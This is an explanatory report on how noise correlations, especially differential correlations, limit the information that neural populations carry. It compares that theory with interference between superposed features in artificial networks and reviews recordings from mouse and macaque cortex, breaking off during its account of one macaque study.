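# Information-limiting noise correlations and interference between superposed features

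## How neural populations and artificial networks carry information about a variable

A population code represents a variable, such as the orientation of a line, in the joint activity of many neurons. Single neurons respond unreliably, so reading the variable accurately requires combining many of them. The precision gained depends on noise correlations, the part of the variability that neurons share. Artificial neural networks also spread information over many units. A network that stores more properties of its input than it has dimensions cannot keep them fully separate, so a reading of one property picks up traces of the others. Researchers call this interference and often describe it as noise, although the units need not behave randomly. Neuroscientists have a developed theory of when shared noise limits information, but how far it applies to interference is an open question.

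### Signal and noise in a neural population

Let s be the variable, such as the orientation of a bar on a screen, in degrees. An experimenter shows the bar at one orientation many times and counts each neuron's spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal. The counts vary from one showing to the next. The average counts for all the neurons form a vector μ(s), the mean response. Its derivative μ′ describes how fast the mean response changes with s, and in what direction.

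The scatter around the average is the noise, and the noise covariance matrix Σ describes it. At fixed s, the diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of individual neurons, and the other entries are the covariances between pairs. A pair's noise correlation is its covariance divided by the product of the two neurons' standard deviations, and it lies between −1 and 1. Kohn, Coen-Cagli and colleagues (2016) report in *Correlations and Neuronal Population Information* that the average noise correlation in the cortex is usually between 0.01 and 0.2.

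*The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations* (Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke, 2021) defines noise as variation in a response between presentations of an identical stimulus. This variation need not be fundamentally random. It may come from chance events in the cell's chemistry, but it may also come from fully deterministic activity, such as interference from the coding of other stimuli, which is important later in this report.

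Noise correlation is easy to confuse with signal correlation, which describes how two neurons' average responses vary together across stimuli. Two neurons whose mean responses rise and fall together as the bar turns have a positive signal correlation, regardless of how their responses vary from trial to trial. Experimenters measure signal correlation by changing the stimulus and noise correlation by repeating it. The two correlations can have opposite signs in the same pair of neurons.

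### Linear Fisher information, with two neurons

A linear decoder estimates s from a weighted sum of the neurons' activity. Linear Fisher information measures how well the best such decoder can detect a small change in s:

I = μ′ᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ′

The best unbiased linear estimate of s has variance 1/I, so its typical error is 1/√I, in the units of s. If the neurons' noise is independent, I is the sum over neurons of squared slope divided by variance, so every neuron with a nonzero slope adds to I.

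If the mean responses of two neurons both rise by one spike per degree, each with a variance of 1, and their noise correlation is c, the formula gives I = 2/(1 + c). The slopes and variances are the same in every row below.

| Noise correlation c | Linear Fisher information | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4 | 0.50° |
| 0 | 2 | 0.71° |
| +0.5 | 1.33 | 0.87° |

The best decoder here adds the two counts. When the noise is positively correlated, both counts tend to be too high together, which looks the same as a turn of the bar. Negatively correlated errors tend to cancel, so the sum varies less than it would with independent noise. One neuron alone has I = 1, so at c = +0.5 the second neuron adds only a third as much information as the first.

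If the second neuron's slope is reversed, so that its mean falls by one spike per degree, the decoder subtracts one response from the other instead of adding them. The two information values then swap, so c = +0.5 gives 4 and c = −0.5 gives 1.33. *Neural correlations, population coding and computation* (Averbeck, Latham and Pouget, 2006) describes this as a general feature of pairs of neurons, with information dropping when signal and noise correlations have the same sign and rising when their signs differ.

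Hu, Zylberberg and Shea-Brown (2014), in *The Sign Rule and Beyond*, proved a version of the sign rule for populations of any size and any tuning. If the signal and noise correlations have opposite signs in every pair, linear Fisher information exceeds its value under independent noise. The converse holds only for weak correlations. For example, in a pair of neurons with slopes 2 and 1 and unit variances, independent noise gives I = 5. A noise correlation of c = 0.5 lowers I to 4, which is what the first neuron carries alone. At c = 0.9, I rises to about 7.4, because the noise is so nearly common to both neurons that a decoder can use the second to estimate the noise and subtract it. Whether a correlation reduces information therefore depends on how the noise is oriented relative to μ′, not on the correlation's size or sign alone.

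Correlations of 0.5 and 0.9 are far above what experimenters usually find, and at realistic values a pair hardly shows the effect. Populations do. In a model that Averbeck and colleagues examined, with correlations of at most 0.1, the correlations changed the information in a pair by less than 1% but cut it by a factor of almost 25 in a population of a few thousand. The simplest case extends the first example to N identical neurons, every pair with correlation c:

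I = N / (1 + (N − 1)c)

With independent noise, 100 identical neurons carry 100 times as much information as one neuron, and 1,000 carry 1,000 times as much. If the noise in every pair of neurons has a correlation of c = 0.1, the figures fall to about 9 and 10, as Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke calculate for the equivalent problem of telling two stimuli apart. Adding more neurons never raises the figure above 1/c = 10. A finite limit like this, which information approaches as the population grows, is called a cap. Real neurons are not identical, though, and in a mixed population most patterns of correlation produce no cap. Theorists now single out one pattern that does, the differential correlations described by Moreno-Bote, Beck and colleagues in *Information-limiting correlations* (2014), which shift activity exactly as a change in s would.

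### What the measure leaves out

Linear Fisher information leaves out information that only a nonlinear decoder can extract. Suppose two stimuli evoke the same mean responses in a pair of neurons, but the noise correlation is positive for the first stimulus and negative for the second. Every weighted sum of the responses then has the same mean for both stimuli, so linear Fisher information is zero. A nonlinear decoder can still use the difference in correlation to tell the stimuli apart by multiplying the two neurons' deviations from their means, since the product tends to be positive for the first stimulus and negative for the second.

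Reviewers differ on how much this matters in the brain. Kohn and colleagues acknowledge that full Fisher information, which places no restriction on the decoder, can be substantially larger than linear Fisher information. They still defend the linear measure as reasonable because the two quantities are equal for a broad family of response distributions. Recorded responses to orientation in the primary visual cortex and to heading in one other area appear to belong to that family. A biological circuit could also plausibly learn a linear decoder.

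In *How the Brain Might Work*, Pitkow and Angelaki (2017) stress that natural scenes contain nuisance variables, which affect the senses but are irrelevant to the task, like the shadows around a mug whose handle one wants to grasp. These are usually mixed nonlinearly with the variable of interest. For example, a unit's activity might equal the variable of interest, s, when a bar is brighter than its background and −s when it is darker. If bright and dark bars are equally common, the unit's average activity does not depend on s, so a linear decoder gets no information from it, but the square of its activity gives the magnitude of s exactly. Pitkow and Angelaki argue that if linear computation were enough for natural tasks, an animal could connect its sensors directly to its muscles and would not need a brain. Their argument bears on any setting in which other things vary alongside the variable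 of interest, which most laboratory experiments deliberately prevent.

The measure is also local, meaning that it describes small changes around one value of s, and the best weights may differ around another value. For example, a neuron that responds most strongly at 90° and equally at 80° and 100° is informative about small turns near 80° or 100°, but its activity cannot show which of the two is on the screen. Hu and colleagues therefore also use two global measures, which cover the whole range of stimuli. One is the accuracy of the best linear estimate that uses the same weights throughout, and the other is mutual information, from Shannon's theory of communication.

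Kohn and colleagues extend the linear formula to coarse discriminations by replacing the derivative with the difference between the mean responses to two stimuli, divided by the size of the step between them, and averaging the two covariance matrices. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* applied a generalisation of this kind to pairs of directions of a drifting visual stimulus. Under this generalisation, the information of two uncorrelated populations adds, but the formula still compares only two values at a time.

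### Features as directions in an artificial network

At each layer, an artificial network turns its input into a list of m numbers, the activation vector h. One would like to know which properties of the input these numbers record. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of small trained networks, start from the idea that each property, or feature, corresponds to a direction in the m-dimensional space of activations. If feature i has the value aᵢ and the feature direction wᵢ, then

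h = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_d w_d

Suppose that one feature is "is written in French" and another is "mentions a dog". For a French sentence about a dog, the network adds both features' directions to h, each in proportion to its feature's value. This addition is linear, but the features themselves may be very complicated functions of the text. The linear representation hypothesis is that trained networks work this way, at least approximately. It remains a hypothesis because researchers don't start with a list of a real network's features.

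A space of m dimensions has room for at most m mutually perpendicular directions. If the number of features, d, exceeds m, some of their directions must overlap, meaning that their inner product is not zero. Researchers call storing more features than dimensions superposition, and the ratio d/m is the load. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the least possible amount of overlap. For directions of length 1, the squared inner products over all ordered pairs of different features add up to at least d(d − m)/m. This is because the matrix of all inner products has d ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to d, and at most m of them are nonzero. The squares of the eigenvalues sum to the total of all squared entries, and this sum is smallest, at d²/m, when m eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Subtracting the d ones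 on the diagonal gives the bound. Dividing the bound by d gives an average per feature of at least the load minus one. At a load of 5, for example, the average feature's squared overlaps with the others sum to at least 4.

Whether two features overlap depends on the angle between their directions, so looking at single units can mislead. Two features that lie along two separate units do not overlap. Rotating both directions by 45° makes each unit respond to both features, but the directions remain perpendicular and the features still do not interfere. A unit that responds to several unrelated features therefore does not prove superposition.

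To read feature i, a linear decoder takes the inner product of h with some readout vector vᵢ. Shi and colleagues allow for a remainder ξ in h, which covers noise and any structure that the listed features miss, and split the result into three parts:

vᵢᵀh = (vᵢᵀwᵢ)aᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (vᵢᵀwⱼ)aⱼ + vᵢᵀξ

The first term is the signal, which is the wanted value times a constant. The middle sum is the interference, or crosstalk. Every other active feature contributes to it in proportion to the feature's value and to the overlap between its direction and the readout. The last term is the residual. If the network is deterministic and all its features have been listed, the residual is zero but the interference remains.

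The smallest useful example has three features in two dimensions, a load of 1.5. The features are represented by three arrows of length 1 that start at the same point and lie 120° apart, so each pair has an inner product of −½. Each arrow also serves as the readout for its feature. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the readouts are 1, −½ and −½. The first is correct and the other two are interference, which a decoder could remove by setting negative readouts to zero if feature values are never negative. If features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1, their readouts are both ½, because each feature subtracts half of its value from the other's readout. If all three are active with value 1, the arrows cancel and h is zero, just as it is when no feature is active.

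Choosing a different readout vector for feature 1 helps only in part. A vector perpendicular to w₂ removes the interference from feature 2. If it is scaled to read feature 1 at full strength, its inner product with w₃ is −1, which doubles the interference from feature 3. Only the zero vector in the plane is perpendicular to both w₂ and w₃.

### Whether interference counts as noise

In the neural experiment, s stays fixed and the noise varies. A deterministic network always produces the same h for the same input. But if we hold a single feature fixed and let the rest of the input vary, h scatters because the other features change. This scatter could count as noise under Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke's procedural definition, and the neural quantities have natural counterparts in the network.

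| | Neural population | Deterministic network |
|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | the variable s | the value aᵢ of one feature |
| Varies | activity across repeated trials | the values of the other features |
| μ′ | change in mean activity with s | wᵢ, if the other features vary independently of feature i |
| Σ | covariance across trials | covariance of the other features' summed contributions to h |

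If features 2 and 3 in the three-arrow example vary independently, each with variance 1, the linear Fisher information about feature 1 is 2. This is the same as for the two neurons with independent noise in the first example, although nothing in the network is random. Without feature 3, the information would be infinite, because the readout perpendicular to w₂ would have no error.

The formula yields a number for interference, but that does not show that interference is like neural noise. Neural noise is usually not worth estimating for its own sake, whereas the other features are part of what the network represents, so a decoder might estimate them jointly with the first one and correct for them. Eurich (2002) treated several stimuli shown at once to a neural population in this way, analysing Fisher information in a compound space made up of the features of all the stimuli, even for the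 simple case in which the responses add. Interference also may not always hurt. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) report in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that it can be constructive when features tend to occur together.

A finite value in two dimensions does not establish a cap, which must hold as the network grows. If the number of dimensions m rises while the number of features d stays fixed, the load falls, and once m reaches d the feature directions can all be perpendicular. If d grows in proportion to m, the load stays constant and overlap remains unavoidable at every size. The question is whether, in the second case, the other features act on a readout as differential correlations do and keep the information about each feature below a fixed value.

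## The argument that only differential correlations cap information

Neuroscientists first thought that every positive correlation limits information, then that hardly any do. After two decades, they concluded that only differential correlations do. Their view changed each time someone considered a better decoder or a more realistic population. The final conclusion follows from a short algebraic argument.

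### From averaging to better decoders

In *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance* (1994), Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome reported recordings from pairs of neurons in the macaque middle temporal area, which responds to visual motion. According to Kohn and colleagues, Zohary's team wanted to know why a monkey judging motion did not do much better than the most sensitive single neuron they had recorded. If the neurons' noise were independent, pooling many neurons should have made the monkey far more accurate. The team found that neurons with similar preferences shared some of their noise, and averaging cannot remove the shared part.

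In *The Effect of Correlated Variability on the Accuracy of a Population Code*, Abbott and Dayan (1999) calculate that if every neuron has variance σ² and every pair has noise correlation c, the variance of the average response levels off at cσ² as neurons are added. This is why information is capped in a population of identical neurons. In the middle temporal area, c is estimated at about 0.1 to 0.2, which led Shadlen and Newsome to suggest that accuracy would stop improving beyond about 100 neurons.

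This holds for a decoder that averages, but a decoder does not have to average. Abbott and Dayan consider a sum that adds half of the neurons' responses and subtracts the other half. Its variance, after division by N, is σ²(1 − c)/N. That falls towards zero as the population grows, and positive correlation makes it smaller. They admit that the example is a bit contrived, since the subtraction could also remove the signal. Whether it does depends on how the neurons' slopes differ, so they calculated the Fisher information, which allows for the best choice of weights. For large N, with the same uniform correlation, it is approximately

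I ≈ N × (variance of the slopes across neurons) / [σ²(1 − c)]

The cap of 1/c for identical neurons is therefore a special case, in which the slopes have no variance. Suppose that half of the neurons have a slope of 1.1 spikes per degree and the other half 0.9, with σ² = 1 and c = 0.1. Abbott and Dayan's exact formula gives an information of 10.3 for 100 neurons, 21 for 1,000 and 121 for 10,000. With identical slopes of 1, the information never exceeds 10. A difference of 10% either way is enough for some signal to remain when the decoder subtracts one group's responses from the other's to cancel the noise they share.

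Abbott and Dayan also tried limited-range correlations, which are strongest between neurons with similar preferred stimuli. Information again grew in proportion to N, whereas Kohn and colleagues say that these correlations make information level off when all the tuning curves have the same shape. The accounts differ in what stays fixed as the population grows. Abbott and Dayan fixed the correlation between immediate neighbours, so as more neurons cover the same range of orientations, each one shares its noise with a narrower band of orientations. If the band keeps its width in degrees instead, the correlation between neighbours approaches 1, and Abbott and Dayan's formula also gives a cap.

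Kohn and colleagues explain the levelling off by picturing the neurons lined up by preferred orientation. A bar then evokes a hill of activity centred on the bar's orientation. Noise common to all neurons raises or lowers the whole hill but doesn't move it sideways. Limited-range noise can raise one flank and lower the other, which shifts the hill much as rotating the bar would.

But real tuning curves vary in height and shape. Shamir and Sompolinsky (2006), in *Implications of neuronal diversity on population coding*, and Ecker and colleagues (2011), in *The effect of noise correlations in populations of diversely tuned neurons*, studied populations with this variety and found that information could keep growing despite limited-range correlations. The variety makes the hill jagged. When the bar turns, neighbouring neurons change by different amounts while the noise they share stays nearly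 the same, so a decoder can compare them and separate the turn from the noise. Theorists then had no explanation of what, if anything, would cap information in a realistic population.

### Deriving the cap

Moreno-Bote and colleagues argued that noise caps information when no choice of weights can separate it from a change in s. Kohn and colleagues illustrate this with an experimenter who secretly turns the bar by a small random angle on every trial. A turn of δ degrees shifts the population's activity by δμ′, so if the angles have mean zero and variance ε (in square degrees), they add εμ′μ′ᵀ to the covariance. For a pair of neurons, the added covariance is ε times the product of their slopes, which is positive if both responses rise or both fall with s, and negative if one rises and the other falls. Noise inside the nervous system can produce the same pattern while the bar stays still.

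Let Σ₀ be the covariance of all the remaining noise, and let I₀ = μ′ᵀΣ₀⁻¹μ′ be the information the population would have with that noise alone. The full covariance is

Σ = Σ₀ + εμ′μ′ᵀ

Linear Fisher information requires the inverse of Σ. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after the addition of a product of two vectors:

Σ⁻¹ = Σ₀⁻¹ − ε Σ₀⁻¹μ′μ′ᵀΣ₀⁻¹ / (1 + ε μ′ᵀΣ₀⁻¹μ′)

Multiplying by μ′ᵀ on the left and μ′ on the right turns every μ′ᵀΣ₀⁻¹μ′ into I₀:

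I = I₀ − εI₀² / (1 + εI₀) = I₀ / (1 + εI₀)

As I₀ grows, I approaches 1/ε. The reciprocal is easier to interpret:

1/I = 1/I₀ + ε

Differential correlations add ε to the variance of every unbiased linear estimate, including the best one, whose variance is 1/I. A decoder with weights v is unbiased for small changes in s if vᵀμ′ = 1, and its variance is then vᵀΣv = vᵀΣ₀v + ε. No weights can reduce the second term without also shrinking the decoder's response to s, so the best weights are the same as they would be without differential correlations.

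Suppose half of the neurons have a slope of +1 spike per degree and the other half −1. Each neuron has independent noise with variance 1, so I₀ = N. Let ε be 0.01 square degrees, equivalent to random turns with a standard deviation of 0.1°.

| Neurons | Information without differential correlations | Information with ε = 0.01 | Typical error without | Typical error with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 0.316° | 0.332° |
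| 100 | 100 | 50 | 0.100° | 0.141° |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 90.9 | 0.032° | 0.105° |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99.0 | 0.010° | 0.1005° |

With 10 neurons, the differential correlations hardly matter. The last 9,000 neurons in the table add only about 8 units of information, and the total can't exceed 100 however many more neurons are added.

This argument reconciles the older results. When every neuron has the same slope, a uniform correlation is differential, because the shared noise shifts every neuron's response by the same amount, just as a change in s does. Kohn and colleagues note that in populations with identically shaped tuning curves, limited-range correlations contain differential correlations. When the tuning curves vary, the noise no longer matches μ′, so it no longer caps information.

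The algebra applies to linear decoders. Suppose that the experimenter's secret turns are always 0.1° clockwise or 0.1° anticlockwise, with equal probability. The variance is again 0.01, so linear Fisher information still cannot exceed 100. But a very large population with otherwise independent noise would encode the displayed angle almost exactly. A bar nominally at 45.00° would appear at 44.90° or 45.10°, and a bar at 45.01° would appear at 44.91° or 45.11°. A nonlinear decoder designed for the two possible turns could tell these cases apart. If the turns follow a Gaussian distribution instead, 1/ε limits the Fisher information available to any decoder.

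### Small correlations beneath large ones

In the table's population, differential correlations contribute a noise correlation of about 0.01 to pairs with the same slope and about −0.01 to pairs with opposite slopes. These nearly cancel, so averaging over all pairs would show almost no correlation.

Differential correlations limit information because they all line up with the signal. Along the direction of μ′, the differential part of the noise has variance ε|μ′|², where |μ′|² is the sum of the squared slopes. With 10,000 neurons this variance is 100, whereas the independent noise has variance 1 in every direction. The differential variance and the squared length of the signal both grow in proportion to N, so adding neurons does not improve their ratio.

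Suppose the same population also has a much larger shared fluctuation, which raises or lowers every neuron's activity together. It accounts for 0.1 of each neuron's variance of 1, and the remaining 0.9 is independent. Noise correlations are now about 0.11 for pairs with the same slope and 0.09 for pairs with opposite slopes, and only the small difference between them is due to the differential part. The best decoder subtracts one half of the population from the other, which cancels the shared fluctuation completely, so I₀ rises from N to N/0.9. The information in 10,000 neurons is then 99.1.

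Replacing the shared fluctuation with independent noise of the same variance would remove nearly all the visible correlation, but information would fall slightly, from 99.1 to 99.0. With 10 neurons, it would fall from 10.0 to 9.1. This is why Moreno-Bote and colleagues concluded that decorrelation does not necessarily increase information.

Other correlations can still greatly reduce information. Kohn and colleagues give the example of a correlation pattern that makes information grow five times more slowly than it would with independent noise, leaving 20% of the information at every population size. Adding this pattern to the population in the table would lower the information in 100 neurons from 50 to 16.7. In 10,000 neurons, the information would fall only from 99.0 to 95.2, because the cap already accounts for most of the error at that size.

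Measurements on small populations can therefore mislead. Experimenters often judge the effect of correlations by shuffling each neuron's trials separately, which removes the correlations but keeps each neuron's own variability. For the population with the shared fluctuation, shuffling 10 neurons would lower the information from 10.0 to 9.9, so the correlations would look slightly helpful. Shuffling 10,000 neurons would raise it from 99 to about 9,900. Kohn and colleagues show a similar reversal in a model with fluctuations that scale all the neurons' responses together, plus a small amount of differential correlation. Simulations can also mislead. When Kohn and colleagues kept half of the measured correlations in a synthetic population and resampled the rest to preserve the general trend, the estimated information no longer showed the cap.

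Whether a pattern is differential also depends on the variable being estimated, since each variable has its own μ′. Noise that limits judgements of orientation may barely affect judgements of contrast. *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding* (2024) reports a comparable example for images, in which positive noise correlations reduced information about large-scale features and increased information about fine detail.

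The same work reports that strong noise correlations can help even in what it calls the information-limiting case. This is consistent with the formula, in which linear Fisher information can only fall when ε rises and everything else stays fixed. Any benefit must come from another change, for example in Σ₀, or from information that the linear measure leaves out.

### Noise that arrives with the signal

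Kanitscheider, Coen-Cagli and Pouget (2015) proposed in *Origin of information-limiting noise correlations* that even an optimal computation in the brain produces differential correlations if its input carries limited information.

The visual system is the standard example. The primary visual cortex receives its input from the retina, which has far fewer output cells than the cortex has neurons. By the data-processing inequality, no operation on a signal can increase the information it carries about its source. If the retina's output has an information of 100 about the bar's orientation, the cortex cannot have more, even with a million neurons. The noise of cortical neurons therefore cannot be independent, because independent noise would let the information grow with every added neuron.

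A linear stage shows how the correlations arise. Let the input neurons have slopes ν′, noise covariance C and information J = ν′ᵀC⁻¹ν′. Their covariance can always be split into two parts:

C = C_rest + (1/J)ν′ν′ᵀ

The remainder C_rest is a valid covariance matrix, meaning that no weighted sum of the neurons' responses has negative variance under it. This is because J is the largest ratio of squared signal to noise variance that any weighted sum can have, so the second part never accounts for more variance than the weighted sum has.

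Now let each neuron in the next layer take a weighted sum of the inputs, with all the weights in a matrix W, and add some noise of its own. The signal in that layer is μ′ = Wν′. The second part of the input noise becomes

(1/J)Wν′ν′ᵀWᵀ = (1/J)μ′μ′ᵀ

This is a differential correlation with ε = 1/J for any W. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* explains that this happens because the same pathway processes both the signal and the input noise. Connections that weakened this noise would weaken the signal equally. If J is 100, the next layer has ε = 0.01, the value in the table, and extra neurons can only bring its information closer to 100.

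*Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* applies this reasoning to models in which information grows in proportion to the number of cortical neurons, and points out that they conflict with the small size of the population that supplies the cortex. A model fitted to current recordings may show no sign of this conflict, because the recordings are too small to reveal the whole covariance matrix.

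Linear Fisher information may rise from one layer to the next if the stage between them is nonlinear. The data-processing inequality limits all the information about s, including the part that only a nonlinear decoder can extract, and a nonlinear stage can convert some of that part into a form that a linear decoder can read. Later layers are then limited by the full information in the input, which may be greater than J.

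If a network's input carries limited information, some noise correlation must remain in the network, however well inhibition tracks excitation. Kohn and colleagues discuss a model by Renart and colleagues (2010) in which inhibition closely tracks excitation and cancels most of the correlation that common inputs would otherwise create. The noise correlations in this model vanish as the network grows. This is consistent with the inequality because the input consists of N independent neurons, so the incoming information grows with the network.

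Suboptimal computation can also cap information, so the cap in the cortex could lie well below what the senses deliver. Kohn and colleagues imagine a large group of independent neurons that together encode a variable precisely, with only one of them projecting to the next area. Even if the next area contains millions of neurons, it can't have more information about the variable than that one neuron supplies. They think such losses are probably a major source of differential correlations, because many of the brain's complex computations are suboptimal. Kanitscheider and colleagues found that, when the input is already limited, poorly suited connections and fluctuations inside the network can lower the limit further.

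The argument about limited input also applies to artificial networks. A network that receives a blurred image starts with an error it cannot undo, whether or not its feature directions overlap.

### How differential correlations survive later noise

In *Robust information propagation through noisy neural circuits*, Zylberberg, Pouget and colleagues (2016) modelled two layers of neurons, with the second adding noise to what it received from the first. They found an advantage in differential correlations.

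For the first layer, they built two versions of a population of 100 neurons. Both had the same tuning curves, nearly the same variability in each neuron and exactly the same linear Fisher information. The first version had differential correlations, and the second had shared noise along a direction at a slight angle to μ′. Even modest noise in the second layer destroyed much more of the information from the second version than from the first. Shuffling increased the information in both versions by about the same amount, so the second version's larger loss was not due to the later noise destroying helpful correlations.

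A two-dimensional example shows the reason. A small change in s moves the mean response horizontally by one unit per degree. Population A has noise of variance 1 in every direction, so its information is 1. Population B has noise of variance 100 along a line about 6° from horizontal and about 0.01 at right angles to that line. Its information is also 1, but nearly all of it comes from the small part of the signal that lies in the low-noise direction. If the next stage adds independent noise of variance 1 in every direction, A retains an information of 0.5. B retains about 0.02, because the added noise raises the variance in its low-noise direction from about 0.01 to about 1.

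For linear stages, Zylberberg and colleagues derived the most information that can get through:

1/I_out = 1/I_in + 1/I_later

Here I_in is the information in the first layer, and I_later is the information the second layer would have if the first were noiseless. Differential correlations reach this optimum whatever the later connections and noise. Other covariances can reach it too, but only if they suit the particular circuit that follows. One of these has the same shape as the effective noise of the second layer, which explains why population A did well. In simulations of neurons that fire only above a threshold, differential correlations again helped information get through, although the paper does not prove this for every nonlinear response.

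The comparison holds I_in fixed, so it is not a reason to add differential noise to an existing population. Adding it would lower I_in, by the formula derived earlier. The benefit is that a population already close to its cap loses little more information at the second layer. If I_in is 99 and the second layer is large enough for I_later to be 10,000, about 98 remains.

### Testing the word "only"

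The Sherman–Morrison derivation shows that differential correlations with a fixed ε cap information, but not that every cap comes from them. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, point out that the original proof of this second, stronger claim covered only specific noise covariances. They prove it for general covariances under subsampling, where an experimenter measures growing subsets of one fixed population.

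Under subsampling, adding a neuron cannot reduce the information, since a decoder can give the new neuron zero weight. The information I_N in N neurons therefore never falls as N grows. Even a neuron whose mean response does not change with s may add information, if the decoder can use it to subtract noise it shares with other neurons. Suppose I_N approaches a finite value I∞ without reaching it at any finite N.

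The next step is to set ε = 1/I∞ and subtract the corresponding differential part:

Σ₀ = Σ − (1/I∞)μ′μ′ᵀ

This Σ₀ must also be a legitimate covariance matrix. The earlier reasoning about the input layer applies again. No weighted sum of the N neurons has a ratio of squared signal to variance above I_N, and I_N is below I∞. The subtraction therefore always removes less variance than the sum has. Rearranging the formula for I then gives the information that would remain without the differential part:

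I₀ = I_N / (1 − I_N/I∞)

As I_N approaches I∞, the denominator approaches zero and I₀ grows without limit. The noise in Σ₀ alone would therefore not cap the information, so under the conditions of the proof, only differential correlations cap it.

The proof concerns how the covariance behaves as the population grows, so applying it to a population of a single size requires care. Ten independent neurons with slopes of ±1 and unit variances have an information of 10. Although their noise is uncorrelated, subtracting εμ′μ′ᵀ from their covariance leaves a valid covariance matrix for any positive ε below 0.1. Being able to subtract such a term at one size is therefore not evidence of a cap, which requires that the same positive ε work at every size.

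Information can also keep growing with N when the largest noise lies close to μ′. Moosavi and colleagues divide the noise into perpendicular directions, each of which contributes information equal to the squared signal along it divided by its noise variance. Under random subsampling, the total squared signal grows in proportion to N. Suppose that 99% of it lies along a direction whose noise variance also grows in proportion to N, and the other 1% lies where the variance stays at 1. With slopes of ±1, that 1% alone contributes an information of 100 in 10,000 neurons and 10,000 in a million.

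In this example, information is capped only if the share outside the noisy direction shrinks at least as fast as 1/N. To keep that share's contribution at 100 or below, the angle between μ′ and the noisy direction could be at most about 6° with 10,000 neurons and 0.6° with a million. Moosavi and colleagues use a more general version of this condition to argue that recordings from the mouse visual cortex show no cap.

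The implication can fail when the smaller populations are not subsamples of the larger ones. For example, one could build a new population for each size, in which every neuron has a slope of 1 and independent noise. If each neuron's variance is 0.091 in a population of 10, 0.99 in a population of 100 and 9.99 in a population of 1,000, the information is 110, 101 and 100.1. If the pattern continues, the information approaches 100 from above, so it is capped even though the noise is uncorrelated. The noise covariance of the population of 10 cannot contain differential correlations with ε = 0.01, because they alone would give it a variance of 0.1 along μ′, more than the 0.091 it has. Choosing a different ε for every population size could make the algebra work, but would only restate the information at each size.

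Moosavi and colleagues suggest that such a case might arise in a brain that grows by producing new neurons. It also matters when comparing artificial networks of different sizes. If researchers train one network with 100 units and another with 1,000, the smaller is not a subset of the larger, and the two may represent the same feature quite differently. If information about a feature levelled off as such networks got larger, this proof would not be enough to show that differential correlations caused the cap.

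## Whether recorded neural populations reach a cap

The algebra behind the cap describes a population that grows without limit, but a real brain area has a fixed number of neurons, and researchers can record only some of them at once. They measure the information in subsamples of the recorded neurons and extrapolate to larger populations. Several groups have concluded that information levels off as neurons are added. In September 2026, however, Moosavi and colleagues published a reanalysis of recordings of about 20,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex and concluded that information keeps growing.

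Some limit must exist, since the cortex cannot carry more information about a stimulus than the eyes deliver. The dispute is whether information levels off within the number of neurons an area has. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* cites estimates that the mouse primary visual cortex has between 283,000 and 655,500 neurons.

### Recordings that suggest a cap

Kafashan and colleagues also make a detailed case for a cap in that paper. They recorded from the primary visual cortex of four awake mice using calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent protein lights up when a neuron is active. The mice passively watched faint stripes drift in one of eight directions. The team recorded between 273 and 386 neurons in each of 16 sessions. About a third of the neurons had no clear tuning, but the team kept them because they can still help a decoder subtract shared noise.

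Information grew more slowly than the number of neurons. When the team shuffled the trials to remove the noise correlations, information grew in proportion to the number of neurons and ended up higher, so the correlations had made the neurons redundant. Redundancy alone does not imply a cap. For example, information that grows as the square root of the number of neurons grows more and more slowly but has no limit.

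To look for a limit, Kafashan and colleagues assumed that without differential correlations each neuron would add the same average amount of information, c. The formula for the cap then becomes

1/I_N = 1/(cN) + 1/I∞

where I_N is the information in N neurons and I∞ is the cap. A plot of 1/I_N against 1/N should be a straight line, and its height where 1/N reaches zero is 1/I∞. A height of zero would mean that there is no cap. The measurements fell almost exactly on straight lines, and for every pair of directions 45° apart the height was significantly above zero. A separate statistical comparison favoured a cap over growth in proportion to N for almost all of these pairs, although in the session that the paper presents in detail the two models' scores were close (−531.6 with a cap and −529.3 without, where lower is better).

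By the same formula, 19I∞/c neurons would carry 95% of I∞. The estimates of this number were all in the tens of thousands, and the team's conservative figure was about 48,000. By that figure, a recorded population of average size (329 neurons) carried about 12% of the information at the cap, and the rest of the curve is extrapolated from the model.

The team also tested whether the estimated cap rises with the contrast of the stimulus. Stripes with more contrast give the eyes more information about their direction, so they should raise a cap that reflects incoming information. In recordings from two more mice, raising the contrast from 10% to 25% clearly increased the information in the recorded neurons in four sessions, and the estimated cap rose in three of them. This fits a cap that depends on the input, although four sessions is a small sample.

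Uninformative neurons could also have made the curves look too flat, so the team searched for a small group of neurons that carried most of the information. About 30% of the neurons carried 90% of the information about one pair of directions, but only about 55% of the information about a neighbouring pair. No small group carried most of the information for all directions, so it is unlikely that a large share of the neurons was uninformative.

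Other recordings also suggest a cap. In *Information-limiting correlations in large neural populations*, Bartolo, Saunders and colleagues (2020) studied hundreds of neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex, which helps to plan actions. Kafashan and colleagues report that information about the direction of the monkey's next eye movement grew more slowly than the number of neurons, and that the estimated population size was similar to their own. That study used only two directions, so it could not test whether a small group of neurons would be enough for a wider range. In *Fundamental bounds on the fidelity of sensory cortical coding*, Rumyantsev, Lecoq and colleagues (2020) used a method that first reduces the recordings to fewer dimensions, and reported that information levelled off. In a preprint, *Strong information-limiting correlations in early visual areas*, Montijn and colleagues (2019)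 argued for strong differential correlations in those areas.

Smith and Parker (2021), in *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information*, looked for differential correlations directly instead of extrapolating. Two macaques watched four patches of flickering dots, whose apparent depth was set by slight differences between the images shown to the left and right eyes. The patches started at the same depth, and when one changed depth, the monkey had to look at it. Over ten sessions, implanted electrodes recorded 195 units (single neurons or small clusters that the electrode cannot separate) in the primary visual cortex and 213 in V4, a later visual area. The average session yielded between about 10 and 33 units per area.

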